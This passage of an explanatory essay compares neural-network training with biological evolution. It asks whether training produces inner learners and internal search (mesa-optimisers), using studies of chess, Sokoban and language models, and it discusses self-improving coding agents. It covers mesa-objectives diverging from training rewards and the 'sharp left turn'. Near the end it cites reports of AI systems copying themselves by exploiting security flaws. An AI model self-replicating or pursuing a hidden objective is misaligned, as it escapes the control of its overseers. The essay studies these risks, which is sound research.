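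The logic circuits of Parter and colleagues are the closest counterpart to a network above the threshold. They adapted faster to new combinations of familiar subgoals but not to random goals. New regression rules are also new only in a limited sense, because each multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. A network that performs ridge regression would still fit a straight line to examples from a curve.

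Beyond this, the comparison is only suggestive. The transformers needed thousands of tasks, but most of the simulated populations experienced only a few environments. None of these simulations tested for a threshold in the number of past environments. The populations also re-adapted through mutation, whereas in-context learning is closer to plasticity.

Tasks also change constantly during training. In the simulations of Kouvaris and colleagues, very fast switching produced only a compromise. A transformer can avoid this because the examples in each prompt show which rule applies, and the simulated organisms had no such cue.

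## Whether training selects for internal search

A transformer that performs regression on its prompt computes one answer from the examples. In chess, by contrast, how good a move is depends on what happens several moves later. One way to solve such problems is internal search, in which a network evaluates several candidate actions or plans before choosing one. Like in-context learning, search can lower the current loss, so training can favor it without selecting for later benefits. Researchers disagree about whether search helps a network enough to justify the resources it uses.

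### What counts as search

A lookup table, a thermostat and a chess engine can all choose good actions, but only the engine searches.

| System | How it chooses | Has a target | Compares alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Retrieves the action stored for the current situation | No | No |
| Thermostat | Measures how far the temperature is from a set value and turns the heating on or off | Yes | No |
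| Chess engine | Generates moves and replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the best move | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat is an example of control, which corrects errors as they arise. Memorised heuristics, such as "attack two pieces at once", are closer to the lookup table, although each covers many situations. A few steps of gradient descent on a prompt improve a single estimate without comparing alternatives, so they do not count as search here.

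Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system searches. A table that stored a chess engine's move for every position would play exactly as the engine does. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) therefore define an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A trained network that runs such a search itself is a mesa-optimiser.

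Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also distinguish plans from search in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. A plan is a sequence of future actions, whereas search generates several plans, predicts their outcomes and selects the best. A network can therefore look ahead along one line of play without searching.

### The argument from compactness

Hubinger and colleagues' main argument for expecting search has three premises:

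1. Some tasks require a complex policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in a great many situations.
2. Training tends to favour compact policies.
3. Search is a compact way to encode a complex policy, because the network stores a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves.

Suppose that storing the route through one maze takes 200 bits, and a program that can solve any maze takes 5,000. Storing the routes through 10 mazes takes 2,000 bits, which is less than the program. Storing the routes through 1,000 mazes takes 200,000 bits, which is far more. The program could also be smaller than the stored route for a single maze, if that maze were long enough.

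A related argument concerns how training divides its effort. Let P be the total optimisation that training can supply, and N the number of situations, each of which needs its own policy. Let x be the amount of optimisation the network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the cost of training it to do so. The total applied to each situation is:

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has P = 100 units to spend, and spending x of them on search supplies f(x) = x/10 units to each situation. With 5 situations, training without search supplies 20 units to each, while spending everything on search supplies only 10. With 50 situations, the figures are 2 and 10. Search is therefore worthwhile with more than 10 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that no two situations share any part of their solution, although heuristics are useful because situations do share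 parts.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also predicts that search is more likely in networks that can store intermediate results, and less likely when training penalises computing time. Gradient descent may also never reach a search algorithm that helps only once most of it is in place. The paper gives theoretical reasons rather than experiments, and predicts mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

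### The cost of searching

The 2022 online essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the second premise. Human programmers prefer short programs because long ones take more time to write. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size and number of computing steps are fixed in advance. The essay's example is a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any of these resources that the network uses for search are unavailable for heuristics.

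A short program can easily need more steps than such a budget allows. A network that explores a maze outwards from the start at one square per step cannot reach an exit 200 squares away in 50 steps. If it had stored the route, it could look up the next turn in a single step.

The essay allows for exceptions. In randomised mazes and other tasks with few regularities, heuristics have little to exploit, so search may take no more computation than they do, and training could then favour it for its compactness. A process that must specify a policy in a short description, as may happen when a genome specifies a brain, would also favour search. The argument does not apply to control, so training could still produce networks that pursue targets as a thermostat does.

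The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied with two arguments that search can take fewer resources than this. One is that some heuristics are useful for many kinds of search. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives a straight-line distance to the exit, which helps in choosing where to look first, and dropping a constraint can guide search in many other problems. The other is that search is recursive. Planning a journey includes the smaller problem of reaching the airport, which the same method can solve. A network that faces many tasks could therefore use one search procedure for all of them, reducing the resources needed per task.

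The two sides also mean different things by "search". Wentworth counts any general problem-solving method, including people's use of subproblems and analogies. The essay calls such reasoning "not very search-like", because people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities. A network that used a general problem-solving method but considered few options would support Wentworth without refuting the essay.

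### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, combines a hand-coded tree search with a network that suggests promising moves. In the discussion below the 2022 essay, its author expected AlphaZero's network not to search when used alone. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one pass. Without the tree search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

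The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and selected about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal activity for the h4 square should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that greatly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. They ran the network on both positions and copied its activity for one square at a time from the changed position into the original. Copying the activity for the destination of the third move, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in the tenth layer, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the square of the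 first move and the one that differed between the positions, the most influential square lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Disabling that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

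These tests show that the network uses a future move to choose its current one, but not that it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers alternative sequences of moves and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

Leela's training rewarded its network for predicting what a tree search would choose, which makes it an unusually favourable case for finding internal search. But chess has many regularities that heuristics can exploit, so it doesn't clearly fall under the essay's exception for randomised mazes. The results are therefore some evidence that look-ahead can be a worthwhile use of a fixed amount of computation, at least in difficult positions.

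The network does not always follow its look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but chose a different one at the end. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these "forgotten" puzzles. In 87.3 per cent of them the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers weakened its tendency to play safe, it solved 71.7 per cent of them. It thus seems that look-ahead influences the network's choice of move but that learned habits can override it.

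### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine DRC, a type of network that learns the game by reinforcement learning and has no built-in model of what its actions will do. The main version studied runs its three layers three times before each move and carries activity over to the next move.

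Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates their predicted consequences and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next enter it or push a box off it. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network began with a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

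To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution and edited the network's activity to represent the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the longer route in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box along the longer route in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

The plans also improve with time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves at the start, its predicted routes became more accurate. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six waiting moves raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. The agent sometimes gained time on its own by walking in circles before an irreversible push. Its plans changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times.

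That study found no sign that the network held several plans at once and scored them. It tentatively concluded that the network improved its plan by heuristics, without explicit search. But a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found competing paths and a mechanism for choosing between them:

1. The network starts short path segments at boxes and targets.
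2. It extends them a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles create negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it.
4. Where paths lead in different directions from the same square, the more active one suppresses the others.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, then one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for the fourth step, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other trained networks. This meets the definition of internal search, although the network evaluates paths by crude extension and suppression, not by calculating the value of each complete plan.

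Sokoban has nearly every feature that should favour search. The training set contained 900,000 levels, heuristics often fail, and the network can store intermediate results. DRC also uses the same weights at every square and in every repetition, so as soon as it learns a rule for extending a path by one square, it can apply that rule anywhere on the board. A standard transformer has different weights in each layer and would have to learn each repetition separately. The Sokoban results therefore confirm that gradient descent can find search where both sides would expect it, but they are weaker evidence about tasks that heuristics handle well.

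### Planned words in language models

A language model can also prepare for a word it has not yet written. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features representing "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases.

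"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. The tools used gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of all the prompts tried, so the model may have planned in other poems undetected.

Studies from 2026 disagree about how common such planning is. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. By altering a model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line, they could change both the rhyme in the second line and the words before it. They also took second lines that the models had written without interference, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the models to fill in that word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had been leading up to it.

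In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has a representation of a particular word or concept that both causes the model to write it and shapes the text before it. One of their tests asks the model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" because "accountant" should follow. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Strengthening the features for the planned word greatly improved the performance of the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. These models seem to have part of the mechanism, which suggests that planning can develop gradually.

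In couplets, however, Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early but seldom chose the earlier words in the line to fit it. Maar and colleagues counted any shift towards a family of rhyming words as evidence of planning, so their test may detect weaker forms of it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that whether a model forms a distinct planning site depends on its size and architecture.

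*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that the internal activity of two models predicted their later output much less accurately the further ahead it was. Even accurate predictions would not prove planning, because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable far in advance without needing a plan.

The evidence for search in these models is weaker than the evidence for planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented two possible rhymes, but the experiments do not show that it predicted the line each rhyme would lead to and compared the two lines. It could simply have used the word with the strongest associations.

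### Search in written reasoning

The essay's limit of 50 steps applies to one pass through a network, which produces one token. A model that writes out its reasoning reads each token back before producing the next, so 1,000 tokens allow 50,000 sequential steps, and the text stores intermediate results. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers can favour long reasoning when the extra steps make those answers more reliable. This greatly weakens the argument from fixed compute, although each pass is still limited to 50 steps.

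Written reasoning also makes it easier for training to produce search. Gandhi's comparison of Qwen and Llama showed that reinforcement learning works much better when a model already has behaviors such as backtracking. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a form of search that the model learned by imitation, whether or not search is the most compact policy.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that gradient training can teach a transformer this kind of search. Each prompt lists one-way links between points and names a start and a target. The model must write out the points it visits in a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the target or a dead end, and after a dead end goes back to the last point with an untried branch. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. A search from A to E could produce the sequence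 A, B, D, B, A, C, E, where the second B and second A are backtracking steps.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that, under gradient flow, a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitable examples and apply it to new graphs. Because the examples demonstrate the search, the result does not show that a model would discover it without demonstrations. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses learning from rewards instead.

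Extra layers can also let a transformer look further ahead before it writes each step. Ma and Sojoudi show that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can check whether the target lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) links along a branch. Each additional layer can double the distance covered, so 5 layers reach 5 links and 10 layers reach 129. A fixed number of layers is therefore less restrictive than the example of exploring a maze one square at a time suggests. This part of the proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

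A model may backtrack in its written reasoning without using that search to choose its answer. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a model trained by reinforcement learning to play noughts and crosses. In one example, the model wrote a plan that required the opponent to play in the centre, which was already occupied. The paper classes the model's move as optimal, but both available moves lose, so the example is weak evidence about planning. In another example, the model wrote that one square was empty when six were, yet still chose an optimal move. The paper concludes that the model was probably responding to features of the prompt rather than searching from an accurate picture of the board. Simple rules are enough to play this game perfectly, so training put little pressure on the model to learn to search.

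### Whether a searching network has its own objective

Researchers could find search inside a network without learning what the network is searching for. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-objective" for the criterion by which a mesa-optimiser chooses among its options. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red objects, and training would reward both equally. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the two criteria would lead to different behaviour.

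A thermostat has an objective but doesn't search, and a system can also search without a lasting objective of its own. In Ma and Sojoudi's task, the prompt supplies a new target each time. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise guided one line of a poem and were not a general aim of the model.

The Sokoban network is the strongest candidate for a network that searches internally by its own criterion. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that it is an agentic mesa-optimiser, meaning that it searches in order to act, unlike a network that only fits a regression. Its internal criterion also differs from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every move, but the activity that represents a path does not record the path's length. The network usually takes a shorter route only because that route connects box and target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make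 it take the longer of two routes.

How well this fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as an explicitly represented objective. The same activity both represents a path and helps determine whether that path is selected. The network tends to select short paths because they spread faster, so it has no obvious separate component that could score any proposed plan.

Leela's network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network had chosen. So a network can contain both look-ahead and an explicit evaluation, yet choose a move that the evaluation ranks lower. To show that an internal evaluation is the network's objective, researchers would need to change it and check that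 the chosen actions change to match.

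## Where training and evolution differ

People who expect training to produce inner learners or searchers often cite natural selection as a precedent, because it produced brains that can learn and search. Both processes change a system in small steps based on how well it currently performs. They are mathematically equivalent in one simple case, which is a useful baseline for judging how much each difference matters.

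### Selection as noisy gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a method that evolves a single network. Each step adds a small random number to every weight. The network keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔL, the network keeps the change with a probability of e^(−βΔL), where a larger β means stricter selection. On average over many independent runs, each step changes the weights by:

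−(βσ²/2) × the slope of the loss

Here σ is the typical size of the random numbers. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

In an earlier example, a network's only weight, w, was 1 and the slope of the loss was −16. If σ is 0.01 and β is 1, the formula gives an average rise in w of 0.0008 per step. A typical mutation changes w by 0.01, so the trend is hard to see over a few steps of a single run. The match is exact only as mutation size approaches zero, although Whitelam and colleagues also observed it in simulations with finite mutations.

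Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives a similar rule for a population:

change in the average genotype = variance × slope of log fitness

This is Lande's equation for the special case in which every part of the genotype has the same variance and no two parts vary together. The variance acts as the step size, and it grows as mutations accumulate. The derivation assumes that organisms reproduce asexually and that a genotype is a list of continuous numbers. It also assumes that these numbers follow a normal distribution, narrow enough for the slope of log fitness to be nearly the same across the population. But many species reproduce sexually, real genomes are made of discrete letters, and a single mutation can have a large effect.

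### The cost of estimating the slope

Gradient descent uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to find the slope of the loss for every weight at once. A population has to estimate the slope from the fitness of its mutants. If each mutant differs from its parent by independent random changes to all the weights, the estimate is the average of the mutants' changes, weighted by how much each mutant improved the loss.

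Along the true gradient, this average is about as long as the gradient itself, which has length g. In every other direction, chance leaves an error of about g/√N. Adding up the squares gives a total length of about g√(1 + d/N). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about:

g / (g√(1 + d/N)) = √(N/(N + d))

A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. With 1,000 mutants and a billion weights, the cosine is about 0.001. Raising it to 0.7 would take a billion mutants.

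If the loss curves equally in all directions, the most a step can reduce it is proportional to the square of the cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient. The best step based on 1,000 mutants would then reduce the loss about a millionth as much as the best step along the true gradient. Backpropagation finds that gradient with only about as much computation as a few evaluations of the loss.

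The penalty is smaller when most directions are flat, because moving in a flat direction doesn't change the loss. If only 10,000 of the billion directions affect the loss, the cosine within those directions is √(1,000/11,000), or 0.30. Evolutionary methods can also compete with gradient-based ones on hard reinforcement-learning problems, according to earlier work that Whitelam and colleagues cite.

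Frank's argument about generalisation depends on evolution settling on the same solutions as gradient descent. The equivalence does not show that it does, because populations also drift among equally fit genotypes.

### One network without rivals

Whitelam and colleagues analysed a method that needs no population, so their result covers only the part of evolution that follows the current fitness gradient upward. It does not cover hitchhiking or lineage selection, which require competing lineages that an ordinary training run lacks.

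This difference affects only the case for trainability, since in-context learning and internal search do not need second-order selection.

### The genomic bottleneck

The comparison so far has matched a network's weights with a genotype. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, prefers to match the genome with the code that defines and trains a network, and evolution with human engineers. Learning during a lifetime then corresponds to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained network.

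The size of the genome supports this view. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. At two bits per letter, it can hold about 6 billion bits. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so storing even one bit for each would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A genome therefore cannot list a brain's connections and has to specify rules by which the brain grows and learns.

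A trained network has no such bottleneck, because copying it copies every weight. A language model can store names, dates and whole passages directly. Grimmer estimates that an unbroken line of people hearing 20,000 words a day would have heard 730 billion words over 100,000 years. A model trained on that much text can keep many of the facts in it, whereas human genes could retain little more than changes that made language easier to learn.

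The bottleneck strengthens the argument from compactness for brains, but it also makes brains a weaker guide to networks, because ordinary training lacks the pressure that may have made learning necessary. In some small transformers, memorised answers eventually replaced in-context learning, as one might expect if storing answers is easy.

### Learning that ends at death

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and its offspring start again from their genes, so fast learning has an immediate benefit. Grimmer models young birds that must identify a series of predators and die with probability ε at each failure. The chance of surviving F failures is (1 − ε)^F. If ε is 1 per cent, a slow learner that fails 40 times has a 67 per cent chance of reaching adulthood, and a fast learner that fails 10 times has a 90 per cent chance. Selection favours the fast learner even if both would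 be equally skilled as adults.

Grimmer shows that this pressure has the same form as the objective of MAML++, a variant of MAML that adds up performance over the whole course of learning. Evolution can therefore favour fast learning through the survival of individuals, without competition between lineages. In ordinary training, each step starts from the previous step's weights, so the network is under no pressure to relearn everything quickly.

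In-context learning starts afresh with each prompt, as an animal's learning does with each lifetime. Evolution is therefore a better model for the origin of in-context learning than for the origin of trainability.

Training and evolution can also differ in how much the environment changes. In Grimmer's example, the predators change from one generation to the next, so genes that encoded particular predators would soon be useless. A network that trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples can memorise them instead. Large language models train on much of their text only once or a few times, so each new passage is somewhat like a new environment, but their training lacks the long, separate phases of the simulations with alternating goals. Reinforcement learning resembles a changing environment more closely, because the examples change as the model's behaviour changes.

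### Whether evolution is evidence about AI

Byrnes argues that evolution is a poor guide to how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The essay defines the evolutionary analogy by three conditions:

1. An automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm.
2. The outer process does most of the design work, so that people may not understand the result.
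3. The inner algorithm is intelligent on its own, without the outer process running.

Byrnes expects AGI to meet at most two of them. One reason is that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms have simple basic principles, but running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so testing millions of candidates is impractical. When Byrnes wrote, people had designed all the well-known learning algorithms themselves.

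In-context learning partly escapes this objection. An inner learner that works through a prompt finishes within seconds, so training can test it millions of times. Nobody programmed the method that the small transformers learned for regression. Byrnes acknowledges that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI, because people constantly update what they know as they think. His essay is more persuasive about the limits of inner learners than about whether training will produce them.

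*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) addresses a more specific prediction, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's general abilities jump suddenly and existing methods of keeping it aligned with human aims stop working. Some people expect this because human abilities grew so quickly after evolution had produced the human brain. They think training could likewise produce an inner learner that improves much faster than training itself.

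For most of history, nearly everything a brain learned was lost at death. Pope considers this waste unusual and attributes the human jump to culture, which began to preserve some of the learning. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This calculation assumes that an update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which Pope considers conservative.

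Training a network does not waste learning in this way, because its updates persist. Pope also points out that MAML originally used 10 to 40 times more computation for inner learning than for outer learning, and that later work got similar results with almost no inner learning. Building AI with a billionfold imbalance would be very inefficient. If each token in a prompt counts as one inner update, a million-token prompt still has about 1,200 times fewer updates than Pope's estimate for a human generation.

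In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that these conditions are stricter than necessary. In his view, an inner optimiser only has to be better at the relevant tasks than the process that created it, not billions of times more powerful, and it doesn't matter whether anyone created it deliberately. He compares AI systems that help with AI research to people who work out how to teach other people, the process Pope credits with the jump in human capabilities. Pope agrees that AI research by AI could cause very rapid progress, but regards it as a different mechanism that researchers should study directly.

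There is also reason to doubt that waste explains the human jump. Animals pass information to their young in many ways besides genes, including imitation, hormones and lasting changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. If the only obstacle had been a lack of ways to pass on learning, it would be surprising that animals with these routes left so much of the benefit unused for so long. The decisive change may have been more like the invention of symbolic language, which made it worthwhile to pass on far more. Pope's account can allow for the older routes if they carried only a limited amount, because each generation would then get the same head start and knowledge would not accumulate. But nobody understands the origin of human culture well enough to rule out a threshold, or to say whether AI systems could cross a similar one.

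The human jump should change expectations more if it would have been unlikely without a general tendency towards such jumps. Suppose the tendency has a 20 per cent probability of existing and, if it exists, would have made the human jump certain. If the waste of learning made the jump certain anyway, the probability stays at 20 per cent. If the waste gave the jump only a 50 per cent chance, the probability rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 per cent. Pope's title is therefore right only if the explanation is close to complete, but even a doubtful explanation makes the evidence fairly weak. Experiments on transformers are more informative about whether inner learners arise at all, because they examine the training process itself.

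### Selection among models and training runs

Lineage selection does occur in AI, but outside the ordinary training run. Developers train many models and build on the ones they prefer. This selection can favour trainability if they compare the models after fine-tuning. A successor may inherit an earlier model's weights, or only its architecture, data and training settings.

Population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, automates part of this process. It trains many networks in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest with copies of stronger ones, slightly altering settings such as the step size. As in the bacterial experiment of Barnett and colleagues, successful lines replace failed ones. But selection usually depends on the current score. Reducing the step size often improves the score at once but slows later learning, so a run whose step size drops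 early can displace runs that would eventually have done better.

Self-modifying coding agents offer a closer parallel to evolution. Each combines a language model with code that gives it instructions and tools. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), an agent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which then takes a programming test. An archive keeps the new agent only if it works and can still edit code, so agents survive only if they can produce further changes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that the language model stays fixed, so offspring inherit changes to the code but not to the weights.

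An agent that programs well may still be poor at improving its own program. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore estimate an agent's capacity for further improvement from the share of tests that its whole clade has passed. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 tests out of 10 and its descendants pass 10 out of 30, while agent B passes 4 out of 10 and its descendants pass 20 out of 30. A itself scores higher than B, but A's clade has passed 40 per cent of its tests and B's has passed 60 per cent, so the system is more likely to choose B as the next parent.

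The researchers compared this method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, another self-improving agent. Both favour parents that score highly themselves. The table gives results for 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and for Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. The correlations are between the measure that guided each system and the best score among an agent's descendants, with more weight given to agents that have more test results.

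| System | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot | Final score, SWE-bench | Final score, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

All three started from the same agent, which scored 40 per cent on SWE-bench and 20.3 per cent on Polyglot. So an agent's own score was a weak guide to how well its descendants would do. The clade measure did better partly because it uses results from some of those descendants, although Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best one. Without the extra weighting, the clade measure's correlation on SWE-bench was 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44.

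On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine was two tasks. SICA also ran into repeated errors less than halfway through that test. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced an agent that also beat its ancestor on tasks outside that set. It scored 40.1 per cent against 34.8, so the gains were not just overfitting. Later systems have scored much higher on the 60 tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a score of 78.3 per cent, but that system used a different language model, so better selection may not be the reason.

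These agents meet some of the conditions that allowed evolvability to evolve in bacteria. Each copy inherits all of its parent's code, so a change that makes later edits more useful stays linked to those edits. Lineages also differ in how much they improve. But the bacteria had to switch repeatedly between two forms, and lineages that failed to switch died out. The coding agents face the same tasks throughout, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gives weak lineages fewer offspring instead of removing them. A language model also writes the edits to improve the agent, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help.

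The Huxley-Gödel Machine's search is also short, since its rule for adding agents allows only about 55 of them with 800 test results. The machine's results show that a clade's past success helps predict its later success, but not that agents became better at improving. To test that, researchers could restart the process many times from early and late agents, as Woods and colleagues did with *E. coli*, and compare the gains from the same number of edits.

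Newer systems supply some of the missing conditions. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to propose changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people designed that procedure and agents could not change it. The rewritable procedure resembles a modifier gene that offspring inherit together with the changes it helped produce. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes another system that scores agents by their descendants, so it can keep edits whose benefit comes later. Selection can also change over time. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent.

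In all these systems, people decide what counts as success and control which agents reproduce. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this a "breeder" scenario and contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection comes from an open environment. They warned about the ecosystem scenario, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. They also argue that breeding can go wrong, because tests of an agent's behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

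Copying alone would not produce selection for evolvability. Lineages would also have to compete and differ in how well they adapt. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds at which regulators would treat a deployed system as evolvable. The bacterial experiment suggests measuring how often a lineage produces the change it needs and whether that rate rises over successive rounds of selection.
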